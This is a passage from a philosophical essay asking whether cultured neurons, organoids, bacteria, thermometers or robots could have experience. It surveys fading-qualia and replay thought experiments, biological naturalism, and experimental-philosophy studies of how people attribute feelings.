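We can try to find out whether function or medium matters by keeping one and changing the other. Suppose engineers replaced the cells of a culture one by one with silicon parts that did the same job.

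### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses a replacement of this kind in a human brain to argue that two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. To test this principle, he supposes that a robot feels nothing even though its silicon chips are organised exactly like the neurons in his own brain.

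We can imagine a series of systems between Chalmers and the robot, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last. Every chip responds to its inputs just as the neuron it replaced did, so every system in the series behaves as he does. He has experience and the robot by assumption has none, so along the series the experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

He finds it hard to believe that experience vanishes suddenly. If it did, engineers could make a whole field of experience come and go by switching between one neuron and its chip, and no known fundamental law contains such a jump. When a small cause has a large effect, the effect passes through intermediate values. Even in a ball of uranium, a stray neutron sets off longer and longer chains of fissions as the ball approaches critical mass, and these chains still die out.

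If experience fades instead, it is faint in someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a washed-out pink. He is rational, attentive and not malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is so implausible that we should accept that the robot has experience. He doesn't claim this is a proof.

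Critics answer that Joe would make the same remarks whatever he experienced, so his remarks are no evidence about his experience. People who think silicon can't feel already expect the robot to make false claims about what it feels, and Joe, whose brain is half chips, is a milder example. The argument is most persuasive to people who already believe that a rational being's judgments about its experience can't be very wrong.

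The argument is weaker still for a culture. Suppose that ten thousand cells have some faint experience, which fades as engineers replace them. The culture isn't mistaken about its experience, because it doesn't judge that it has any. Chalmers's main reason for thinking that fading is implausible therefore doesn't apply.

If the human case establishes Chalmers's principle in general, he can still apply it to cultures. A silicon copy would then have the same experience as the original, which might be none. But it is unclear what the copy would have to preserve. Chalmers requires it to match the original in enough detail to determine how the system would behave, which in a person probably means matching single neurons. For a culture playing Pong, the behaviour might be only the paddle's movements, which a much cruder copy could reproduce.

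The argument also assumes that the chips are possible. Chalmers imagines each chip having tiny converters that take in electrical and chemical signals and send out the right ones in response. But a neuron in a dish also uses oxygen and nutrients that its neighbours need, grows new branches, and strengthens or weakens its connections. If any of this affects when other cells fire, the chip has to do it too, and a chip that did all of it would be much like a cell.

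This objection gives us reason to doubt that anyone could make an exact copy, but not that a copy would have experience. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the objection is compatible with Chalmers's principle. The laws of nature may allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Consciousness would then still depend on organisation, but silicon couldn't have it. The argument also doesn't obviously need exact copies. A person can lose many neurons without noticing, so chips with small imperfections might leave Joe's behaviour and judgments largely unchanged.

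### Biological computationalism

In December 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued for a middle position, "biological computationalism", in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews*. They summarise it in Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026). They contrast it with the view that the right organisation produces consciousness in any material, and with biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on the properties of living systems and not on computation alone. They agree that the brain computes, but think its material helps determine which computations it performs.

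Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* lists two features that allow biological systems to support conscious processing. Processing at one scale in these systems can't be separated from processing at other scales, which helps them use energy efficiently. They also compute with both continuously varying quantities and discrete events such as spikes, because they consist largely of fluid.

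Engineers design digital chips to keep different physical scales separate, so a programmer can ignore the exact voltages in a memory cell. In a network of neurons, the concentration of charged atoms, the shape of each neuron's branches and the network's bursts of activity all affect one another. SciTechDaily's *The Brain’s Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* describes the proposal as a shift from finding the right program to finding "the right kind of computing matter".

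A culture has both features to some degree and a thermometer's chip has neither, but one feature alone is not enough. A thermistor's resistance varies continuously until the converter turns it into a count, and a mercury thermometer is both continuous and fluid. Large and small eddies in a turbulent river constantly affect one another, and Wolpert and Korbel list turbulent flows among the natural systems that people view as computing.

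Milinkovic and Aru can exclude the river because it has no metabolism. But a liver has one, and its cells also combine continuous chemistry with processes at several scales. The two features may be necessary for experience, but a culture could have both and still lack something else experience requires.

It is also debatable whether the brain, as they describe it, computes. By Piccinini's definition, other materials must be able to perform the same computation, so a process that depends on the properties of living cells would not count. This dispute is partly about the word "computation". The substantive question is whether a digital copy that matched a culture's firing, to within the cells' own noise, would lack anything that matters to experience. As in the unfolding argument, we couldn't find out from the outputs.

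### Neurons that replay a recording

Aru had earlier worked on a thought experiment that reverses gradual replacement by keeping the living cells and removing their influence on one another. In Gidon, Aru and Larkum's *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), researchers record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then play the recording back through an electrode in each neuron, which forces the neuron's voltage to follow the recording and overrides any signals from other neurons. The neurons that control her hand fire as before, so she presses the button again, and the reader has to decide whether she still sees green.

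Anyone who thinks the firing causes the experience should say yes, because the firing is identical. The researchers next use light to block every synapse. This changes none of the spikes, since the electrodes already control them all. A surgeon then removes the visual cortex and keeps it alive elsewhere while the recording plays in both pieces. After enough further cuts, the brain consists of scattered neurons, each still firing as recorded. A reader who has said yes at every step must accept that the scattered neurons together see green.

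Nobody can do this to a whole brain. When the thought experiment appeared, the largest electrode array had 65,536 channels. But researchers had already replayed a recorded spike on one side of a squid's giant synapse, and the cell on the other side responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike.

Gidon and colleagues think that several theories give no explicit reason to deny that the scattered brain is conscious. Francis Crick and Christof Koch attributed experience to the firing of particular neurons, and the replay makes those neurons fire. The replay is also a problem for Lamme's theory if feedback matters only because it makes certain cells fire. It reproduces the whole pattern of ignition and broadcasting that workspace theory describes. Gidon and colleagues add that a theory of their own, about how certain cells in the cortex combine their inputs, doesn't settle whether the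 scattered brain is conscious either.

Supporters of the workspace theory can reasonably reply, though, that no part of the brain uses what is broadcast during the replay. Gidon and colleagues worry that theorists might add such a requirement only to avoid concluding that the scattered brain has experience, but use was always part of the idea of a workspace. The thought experiment is a stronger objection to accounts that identify experience with a pattern of firing alone.

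Integrated information theory implies that the woman loses consciousness at the first replay, because the electrodes prevent her neurons from affecting one another. Chalmers's principle no longer guarantees that she has any experience, because her brain is no longer organised like one that can see. If someone showed her a red light during the replay, her neurons would still fire as though she had seen green.

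Gidon and colleagues compare the brain to other organs. If we replayed the activity of a heart's cells, the heart would still pump blood, and a stomach would still digest, so it may seem odd if replaying a brain's activity didn't produce experience. One possible difference is that a heart's cells act on blood, while experience may consist in what neurons do to one another. A replay could reproduce the neurons' activity without those interactions, just as two loudspeakers playing the two halves of a telephone call reproduce the sounds of a conversation without responding to each other.

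The requirement about what would have happened faces a harder case. Suppose that the electrodes only monitor the neurons, and would intervene only if a voltage departed from the recording. The researchers show the woman the green light again, and every neuron happens to fire exactly as before, so the electrodes do nothing and her neurons make one another fire normally. Yet if the light had been red, the electrodes would have made her neurons fire in the same way. The requirement that excluded the rock therefore seems to exclude her brain too, but it is hard to believe that the electrodes could remove her experience without doing anything.

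Chalmers says that a similar problem, raised by the philosopher Tim Maudlin in 1989, needs separate treatment. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, returns to Putnam's rock and argues for a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every ordinary object goes through the same series of states as a program does on one particular run. If only what actually happens can matter to experience, the rock is a problem again.

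One reply is to treat the neurons alone as the system and the electrodes as part of their surroundings. The neurons would still respond normally if nothing interfered, so the woman keeps her experience and the rock is still excluded. But whether she has experience then depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, a problem that already arose with the thermostat.

Replaying a culture's activity wouldn't tell us whether it has experience, because the culture can't report anything. In the woman's case, the recording itself produces the report. Gidon and colleagues see a more promising test in implants for blind people, which produce visual experiences by stimulating the visual cortex. If neurons have to influence one another for experience to occur, controlling more and more of them should eventually make what the patient sees worse. The patient could report the change because the implant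 wouldn't control the rest of the brain, but researchers would have to rule out ordinary causes, such as stimulation spreading to the wrong cells.

The replay also illustrates how experience might not depend on computation at all. Some theorists associate consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. In their view, the woman could go on seeing green with every synapse blocked if the field stayed the same, but might stop when the surgeon moved her visual cortex and changed the field's shape. Two chips running the same program could then differ in experience because their wires were arranged differently. These theorists would still have to explain which fields come with experience, since a thermometer's circuit also produces a field.

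## Whether being alive marks the line

A thermometer's chip computes and its circuit produces an electromagnetic field, but unlike neurons, a thermometer isn't alive. Many people would say this is the difference that matters. Wilson reports that Chalmers considered this objection in the case of his thermostat and found it hard to see why being alive should make a "principled difference".

Biological naturalists try to explain why being alive marks the line. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defines their view as the claim that only living systems have experience, though perhaps not all of them do. Biopsychism is the stronger claim that every living system has experience. In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad formulates a similar requirement to biological naturalism, that only things with biological states can have experiences.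 By itself, this requirement excludes the thermometer but not the dish, since cultured cells have biological states. Other versions are more specific about which biological properties matter, and they differ on whether they exclude the dish.

### Causal powers and electrochemical signals

Searle thinks that biological causal powers produce experience, and a simulation of a brain need not have them. Seth compares such a simulation to a weather-forecasting computer, in which nothing gets wet. Only someone who already believes that computing is enough for experience has reason to expect the simulation to have it. Searle's view excludes the thermometer because its semiconductor bead and chip presumably lack the powers of neurons, but we can't check this without knowing which powers matter.

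The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that how information travels in a system might mark the line. In June 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient, Block replied on Twitter that in the only systems we are sure are sentient, information travels mainly by electrical signals that turn into chemical signals and back again. "Sentient" here means having experience, not merely responding to things. Block called this “one obvious fact” about those systems and said we would be foolish to think it unimportant. Pelczar quotes the post in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*.

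A digital thermometer's signal stays electrical from the thermistor to the display. The chemical reaction in its battery carries no information about temperature. The culture meets Block's condition because its cells communicate across chemical synapses. The human gut also meets it, with hundreds of millions of neurons in its walls, but as far as anyone knows, the gut has no experience of its own. Electrochemical signalling may be necessary for experience, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

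The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that electrochemical signalling explains much about experience. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he points out that a brain that only broadcast chemicals would be slow, and a purely electrical one would be fast but hard to rewire through learning. Any fairly complex nervous system might therefore end up using both. That would explain why every animal we are sure has experience also has electrochemical signalling, even if the two are not connected.

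According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block has since developed the idea, arguing that experience may depend on the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations, and not only on the computations. He admits that those processes could be described as computing too, but says that further down we reach something that doesn't compute. The same is true of a thermometer, though, because its 0s and 1s are voltages, which depend on the behaviour of electrons. Block needs a reason to think that what lies beneath the computing matters in neurons but not in chips.

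### Metabolism

Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* starts with metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell takes in energy and raw materials and uses them to maintain itself. This chemistry happens in water at a scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, where large molecules shake constantly and water molecules hit each of them trillions of times a second. The cell's working parts can't overpower this motion, but they bias it so that vast numbers of mostly random movements produce useful results.

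The inside of a neuron is nothing like the mill Leibniz imagined walking through. Godfrey-Smith thinks mechanism and feeling seem so far apart partly because we imagine large, rigid parts pushing one another, and that the contrast weakens when we imagine what cells actually do. That is a fair point about our intuitions, but the molecules in a glass of water are also in constant random motion. A cell differs from the water because it controls this motion to keep itself going.

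Even bacteria use their senses to maintain themselves. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds ago. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith says that simple organisms have a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera, which also senses and computes but doesn't control its own boundary or maintain a metabolism. A digital thermometer is like the camera in these respects. A thermostat acts on what it senses, but it does so to regulate the room's temperature rather than to maintain itself.

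He doesn't think this minimal point of view is enough for experience, which in his view requires richer kinds of sensing and action.

### Activity across a whole brain

In his later paper, Godfrey-Smith proposes that nervous systems are special because they combine two kinds of activity. In the first, neurons affect specific other neurons through synapses. In the second, charged atoms move across the membranes of many cells, in flows often too weak to trigger spikes, and this produces rhythms over large areas that researchers can record as brain waves.

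He argues partly from what experience is like. A person may see a room, hear traffic, feel tired and worry about something at once, and all of this belongs to one overall state. A pattern of activity that spreads through the brain, and that every sense can disturb, would naturally be unified in this way, whereas a thermometer has one number that depends on one sensor.

Experiments on fruit flies link the rhythms to attention. Martyna Grabowska and others in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. A fly's brain activity normally matched the flicker of the large object, which flies prefer. The researchers then activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to associate the small object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object. A rhythm of roughly 20 to 30 cycles a second, which the brain itself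 generates, also synchronized with the small object's flicker. In earlier work, a response in the same frequency range was much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

These results link the rhythms to experience only if a fly's attention comes with experience, which is part of what we want to find out. Block has also questioned how much the rhythms matter. Modern electric lights flicker, so if the rhythms matter as much as Godfrey-Smith thinks, the flicker should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question. Strobe lights do make many people see vivid patterns with their eyes closed, though ordinary signals from the eye might explain that.

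### Keeping a body alive

Seth ties experience to life through the body, starting from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and its sensors indicate 36 °C, it could remove the error by changing the prediction to 36 °C. But an animal that did nothing else would soon freeze, so the brain treats 37 °C as a target and makes the muscles shiver to reach it. Seth thinks that predictions used to control the body explain why emotions feel good or bad, while predictions used to find out what is around us explain why we see objects laid out in space.

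Thermostats and living systems both have targets, but Seth adds that living systems also produce themselves. A cell continually makes its own components and the boundary around them, which biologists call autopoiesis. A car factory makes cars but not itself, and a thermometer makes neither its parts nor its case. Seth argues that in living things, we can't separate what a system is from what it does. He cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who found that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. These spikes are part of the brain's signalling and also help keep the cell alive.

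Seth uses the free energy principle to extend the argument from brains to single cells. To stay alive, a system must remain within a narrow range of states, because "there are many more ways of being mush", and it can do this by reducing free energy. Metabolism also reduces a quantity called free energy, and Seth suggests that the two quantities may be the same in some physical sense.

Among the results he cites is Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy that a system must spend to erase one bit of information:

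$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 37 °C the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same limit applies to a neuron and to a thermometer's memory at that temperature, so a connection between information and energy is not special to living things. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means, and his point about emotions doesn't depend on it.

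In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. For example, a laptop that turns on a fan when its processor gets hot regulates its own temperature, and a candle flame helps to feed itself by melting the wax that rises up the wick. Neither makes its own parts, so requiring autopoiesis would still exclude them. But Seth's most convincing link to experience is between emotion and regulating a body, and a system could do some of that regulation without autopoiesis.

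### What keeps the dish alive

A neuron in a dish makes its own proteins, repairs its membrane and maintains the difference in charge that lets it fire. But the culture as a whole can't maintain itself. It needs an incubator to keep it warm and a technician to replace its fluid. Its firing may protect individual cells, as Chintaluri and Vogels found, but no pattern of firing can warm the dish or bring more food, so even a culture that played Pong perfectly would die if no one changed the fluid.

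Seth's argument applies better to the cells than to the network they form. If experience begins with a brain's predictions about the body it keeps alive, a culture lacks that starting point because it has no body. If life matters for experience, as Seth argues, he thinks embodiment is probably very important and perhaps necessary. He also allows that experience might be biological without requiring a body, and calls organoids an interesting test case.

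Depending on others for survival doesn't rule out experience. A patient in intensive care may need a ventilator, a feeding tube and a heated blanket and still be awake and frightened. But the patient's brain receives signals from a body it has regulated for years, while the cells in a culture have never done either as a network.

Engineers could let a culture's firing run the pump that supplies its fresh fluid, so that it would starve if it fired in the wrong pattern. At first, its cells and connections could be identical to those of a culture with an automatic pump. It is hard to see how a difference outside the cells could immediately produce a feeling in them. Someone who accepts Seth's argument could reply that the network would have to develop while regulating its supply, and would end up organised differently. This requirement seems reasonable, and it would exclude a culture that had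 only played a game.

The dish has a better chance under Godfrey-Smith's account, because it has synapses and activity that involves the whole network. He excludes plants and bacteria, but calls organoids "a different matter" and expects they may pose practical problems quite soon. He finds the relevant patterns in flies, which have about 200,000 neurons, and even in *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand. The Pong cultures had more cells than either animal has neurons. However, a burst that spreads across a whole dish doesn't much resemble a rhythm that follows an animal's attention. His account also gives a role to sensing and acting from a point of view, which a culture does very little.

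### Bacteria, plants and livers

If being alive is enough for experience, then bacteria have experience. The psychologist Arthur Reber accepts this. According to his theory, the cellular basis of consciousness, even the simplest cells feel, and all other minds evolved from theirs.

Godfrey-Smith describes an argument for the same conclusion. Cognition comes in degrees, and *E. coli* has a very simple form of it, so if experience is just what cognition feels like from the inside, *E. coli* would have a very simple form of experience. He doesn't dismiss this view entirely, and he notes that it doesn't imply that rocks, thermostats or phones have experience.

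The supposition is doubtful, though, because much of the processing in a human brain produces no experience. Godfrey-Smith himself describes research suggesting that one stream of visual processing guides reaching without producing visual experience. He thinks simple feelings such as pain and thirst could still be much older than the elaborate processing that accompanies most human experience. If so, animals with simple nervous systems could have experience, but this doesn't give us much reason to expect it in bacteria.

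If being alive is enough for experience, other living cells have it as well as neurons. A liver cell makes its own parts, controls its boundary and responds to chemical signals, so a human liver would contain more than a hundred billion subjects of experience. The kidney cells that Kagan and colleagues used as a control in the Pong experiment would have experience too. People who worry about the neurons in that experiment rarely worry about the kidney cells, so they must be relying on a criterion other than being alive.

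Plants don't settle the matter either. A Venus flytrap usually closes only when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice in quick succession, and anaesthetics can stop it from closing. The anaesthetic could just be interfering with the electrical signals that close the trap, though a biopsychist might take the effect as a sign that the drug removes the plant's experience.

Those who think life is necessary but not sufficient for experience don't have to say that livers have it, but they still have to say which living things do. Seth leaves that question open. Wilson answers that experience belongs to animals that move and protect themselves. A rosebush reacts to its surroundings but doesn't move as a whole and has no nervous system. A coral can't escape what harms it, so she thinks it unlikely to feel pain.

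In her view, experience evolved because animals need to do things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with unexpected events or rehearsing an action mentally. An unconscious mechanism might manage them, but it would use more energy and be more complicated. She says we should be astonished to find experience in things that aren't animals and can't use it, because nothing would explain why they have it.

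Wilson's argument is a good one against experience in a thermometer but a weaker one against experience in a dish. Heart muscle cells in a dish keep beating although they have no blood to pump, because they come from animals in which beating was useful. If a small network of neurons can produce experience in an animal, a similar network might also produce it in a dish, where it has no use. The argument would rule this out only if experience needed the rest of the animal.

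### The known cases are all alive

Everything we are sure has experience is alive, but it also has neurons, learns, regulates a body and has a long line of living ancestors. Because these features occur together in every known case, we can't tell from those cases which ones experience requires. Similarly, until 1828, every known sample of urea came from a living thing. Then Friedrich Wöhler made some in a laboratory, which showed that it doesn't have to come from one.

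Seth answers that the known cases don't favour computing either, so biological naturalism is no more speculative than the view that the right computation is enough. This is fair, but it only shows that the two views are equally speculative. A better reply is that biology could explain particular features of experience, such as why being short of air feels so bad. If a theory based on regulating a body predicted those features in detail and its rivals couldn't, that would be better evidence than the fact that life and experience occur together. So far Seth's explanations are more convincing for emotions than for the look of red.

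Someone under general anaesthesia is still alive and metabolising but apparently has no experience, while the large-scale activity of their brain has changed a great deal. This favours Godfrey-Smith's rhythms over metabolism as the explanation of why a person is conscious at one time and unconscious at another. According to Seth, the biochemist Nick Lane proposes instead that anaesthetics disrupt mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, and with them the electromagnetic fields that metabolism produces. But even if metabolism continued unchanged under anaesthesia, it might still be necessary for experience, just as a fire needs oxygen but can be put out while oxygen remains in the room.

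In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel considers two reasons why experience might require life. The first is that only living things can achieve the sophisticated abilities that experience requires. He objects that an ordinary computer seems able to do the leading candidates, such as broadcasting information or monitoring its own states. The second is that the low-level processes of living cells matter even when a computer has the same abilities. Two systems could then match in all the psychological respects we normally associate with experience while only one of them has it. He thinks this is possible but needs an argument.

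He also argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with many different chemistries, and that it would be odd if only those with chemistry like ours had experience. This argument challenges the view that experience requires our particular molecules, but not the view that it requires life, because evolved aliens would be alive too. Seth accepts that living systems might not be based on carbon. Block may also be flexible about chemistry. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him, describes him as open to different chemical reactions doing the same job.

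How strongly being alive supports the case for experience in the dish depends on the answer to Schwitzgebel's question. If life matters because of what it enables animals to do, being alive adds little to the case, since the culture can do so little. If the processes inside living cells matter for their own sake, the culture has many of them, and its lack of abilities counts for less. Pelczar draws a similar distinction between the philosopher Rosa Cao, who thinks biology matters because nothing else can perform certain functions, and Block, who thinks it contributes something besides function. Block's view therefore leaves more room for experience in the dish. He told Carroll that simple organisms without much cognition might have experience, and that this is an open empirical question.

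### How the criteria compare

The table applies six proposed criteria to seven systems. "Disputed" means that researchers disagree or the evidence leaves room for disagreement. The entries for integrated information (Φ) follow the later versions of the theory, and nobody has calculated Φ for any of the living systems. The thermostat is a simple one that doesn't learn.

| System | Recurrence | Φ above zero | Learning | A body to regulate | Metabolism | Large-scale dynamics |
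|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Only in memory cells, if any | Only in small parts | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only in memory cells | Only in small parts | No | No, only a room | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, chemical | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neuron culture | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, briefly | No | In each cell; disputed for the whole | Disputed |
| Organoid | Yes | Almost certainly | Disputed | No | In each cell; disputed for the whole | Disputed |
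| Nematode | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Human brain | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The criteria give the same answer for the human brain and almost the same answer for the thermometer, so our confidence about those two cases doesn't help us choose between the criteria. Their answers differ most for the bacterium and the culture. A bacterium has a metabolism and a body to regulate but no nervous system, while a culture has a network of neurons that learns but no body. The bacterium is therefore the stronger candidate for experience if experience comes from staying alive, and the culture is the stronger candidate if it comes from networks.

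The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and meets every criterion except perhaps large-scale dynamics. Godfrey-Smith says he doesn't know whether nematodes have those. By these criteria, the worm is a stronger candidate for experience than a culture with thousands of times as many cells. Anyone who worries about the dish but not about nematodes must be relying on something else, such as the cells being human.

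Counting "yes" entries isn't a good way to rank the systems, because one missing feature could be the one that experience requires. Meeting all six criteria isn't enough either, because a human brain in dreamless sleep would get the same entries as one that is awake. Defenders of Φ can say that sleep lowers it, and defenders of large-scale dynamics can say that the slow waves of sleep are the wrong kind. Neither reply helps someone whose criterion is metabolism or having a body to regulate.

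## How people decide which things can feel

People who worry about a dish of neurons but not about a nematode go by an impression of which things can feel, and have rarely compared the two on recurrence or metabolism. Psychologists have studied such impressions since the 1940s, and some philosophers now run experiments on them too. None of the experiments described here included questions about cultured neurons or organoids, so any conclusion about the dish is an inference.

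### A film of moving shapes

In the best-known early experiment, Heider and Simmel (1944, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*) showed undergraduate women a stop-motion film lasting about two and a half minutes. Two cardboard triangles and a cardboard disc move near a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The large triangle bumps into the small one repeatedly until it stops moving. The disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle follows. In the end the small triangle and the disc leave the screen, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

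The first group, 34 women, only had to write down what happened. One gave an almost entirely geometrical description, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. All the others described living things, mostly people, though two described birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men and a woman.

A second group of 36 viewers were told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers can't show that they would have done so unprompted. But their answers were very similar. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive" or "bad-tempered" for the large triangle, and 34 said that it broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

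The cardboard shapes had no face or flesh, so viewers must have drawn the story from how they moved. Heider and Simmel suggest that viewers saw a fight because of the sudden impacts, and saw the small triangle and the disc as allies because the two moved together.

The film shows how readily certain movements make people use the language of feeling, but finding out what people believe requires asking them directly. Nobody asked these women whether a triangle can feel angry, and they would presumably have said no. People also call the sea angry without believing that it feels anything.

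### Thirteen characters

Asking people directly whether something is conscious is hard because "consciousness" isn't an everyday word. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, counts 21,011 uses of it in a large collection of American English, roughly 13,000 of them from academic articles and scientific blogs. In a database of conversations with children, "hurt" occurs 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times. A child used "conscious" only once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story about a sick rabbit. Experimenters therefore usually ask about particular states, such as pain or hunger.

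*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports results from a website where 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. Each survey covered one question, such as which character is more able to feel pain, and respondents answered it for all 78 pairs of 13 characters. Seven characters were living humans, including a seven-week-old fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities, and six were about the respondent's own attitudes, such as which character they liked more.

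Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next, and found two groups. They called one "experience". Its eleven capacities include hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, but also pride and personality, so it is broader than experience in the sense used here. The other, "agency", includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. They rated the robot low on experience too.

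The two groups also correlated with different moral attitudes. How painful respondents would find it to harm a character correlated strongly with its experience (0.85) and only weakly with its agency (0.26). How much they thought it deserved punishment correlated strongly with its agency (0.82) and only weakly with its experience (0.22).

Because every rating was a comparison, a low score means that respondents thought the robot felt less than most of the others, but it doesn't measure how sure they were that it felt nothing. The number of groups people sort mental capacities into also depends on the method. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it was premature to conclude that people divide mental life into two parts. They asked each participant about many capacities of a single thing, such as a beetle or a robot. According to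 Reuter, this produced three groups: one for the body, with hunger, pain and fear; one for social emotions, such as pride and embarrassment; and one for the mind, with seeing, remembering and choosing. Bertram Malle found roughly the same three in 2019.

In the three-group version, people group seeing with remembering rather than with pain. Someone who thinks this way could accept that a machine sees and still deny that it can feel pain.

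### A company with plans but no feelings

A company makes plans but has no body of its own. In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz gave people sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, and asked how natural each one sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). In some, Acme had beliefs and intentions, and in others it had feelings and other experiences, such as great joy or a vivid image of a purple square. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the test with 51 students and gave another 22 students sentences about ordinary actions.

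| Sentences about Acme | Average ratings, Knobe and Prinz | Average ratings, Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions, decisions | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Feelings and other experiences | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Things companies do, such as suing a rival | Not tested | 6.2 to 6.7 |
| Things only individuals do, such as walking the dog | Not tested | 1.2 to 2.0 |

Knobe and Prinz thought that people deny feelings to a company because of what it is made of. They argued that a company can do what a depressed person does. If Microsoft ran low on cash, for example, one department could warn the others, which would then stop their projects and think about their mistakes.

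Sytsma and Machery reply that hardly anyone pictures a company this way. People may find "Acme is experiencing great joy" odd simply because a company can't smile, laugh "or even wag its tail". The last two rows of the table support this reply, since people distinguish what companies do from what individuals do at least as sharply as they distinguish plans from feelings. People's judgements about feelings might only reflect this difference in behaviour.

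As further evidence, Knobe and Prinz reported that "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored only 2.8. But only the first sentence includes what the regret is about. Reuter describes a 2010 experiment in which Adam Arico tested the two differences separately. Adding the word "feeling" made no difference, whereas adding a phrase like "about the court's ruling" made a large one.

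Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, concludes that the difference between feelings and other mental states disappeared once researchers balanced the sentences. A replication with a design like the original study's did find the difference, though its size varied between cultures. So it is fairly certain that people find the original sentences odd, but less certain that this is because a company has no flesh.

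When people say "Microsoft is worried," they may just mean that the people who work there are worried, and may not be thinking of the company as a single subject. In a 2013 study, Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols asked participants to replace a company's name with a pronoun. Participants were more likely to choose a plural pronoun if the sentence ascribed a mental state to the company, and this was equally true of feelings and other mental states.

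### A robot that sees red

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, compared a person with a single robot doing the same things, to avoid comparing a person with a company. The robot, Jimmy, has a video camera, wheels and two arms for grasping. In one story, Jimmy finds a red box among boxes of other colours and puts it in front of a door. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy doesn't try to move it again. Some participants read the same stories about a human instead.

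Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" on a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes). Reuter reports that people without philosophical training averaged 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. Participants with a background in philosophy mostly denied both, though their average of 3.48 for seeing red was only a little below "not sure" at 4.

This result has held up better than the one about companies. Wyrwa reports that a project to replicate 40 studies in experimental philosophy included this one and again found that non-philosophers were more willing than philosophers to say the robot saw red.

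The main dispute is about what people mean when they say that a robot sees red. A camera connected to a computer can tell red from green, and "seeing red" may mean no more than that. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma 2018) takes up this objection. In 2019, Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir asked people whether the robot "experienced" red, and the average answer was about the same as for "seeing" red. I doubt that this settles the matter, because Reuter reports that people in everyday conversation don't use "experience" to mean what philosophers mean by it.

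Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave people other ways to describe what the robot, Jimmy, did. Participants could choose any number of statements from a list that included "Jimmy detected green", "Jimmy saw green" and "Jimmy identified the green box". Only 7 of the 25 who read about the robot chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of the 28 who read about a human, Timmy, chose the corresponding statement. This suggests that many people say the robot "sees" only when they have no better word.

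Sytsma points out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that only half of the participants agreed that Timmy, a normal student who had just picked out the green box, had detected green. Something about the list must have made people reluctant to agree. Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people and the colour blue, and 42% agreed that the robot saw blue. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box" in a further study, slightly more than half agreed.

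Whether people say that a robot sees depends a good deal on how the question is worded. They more consistently deny that it feels pain, and they also denied it when Sytsma and Ozdemir asked about "experiencing pain". Reuter adds that people group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with pain than with ordinary seeing. This fits the idea that people often treat seeing as registering what is there, and think of it as a felt state mainly when there is nothing outside to see.

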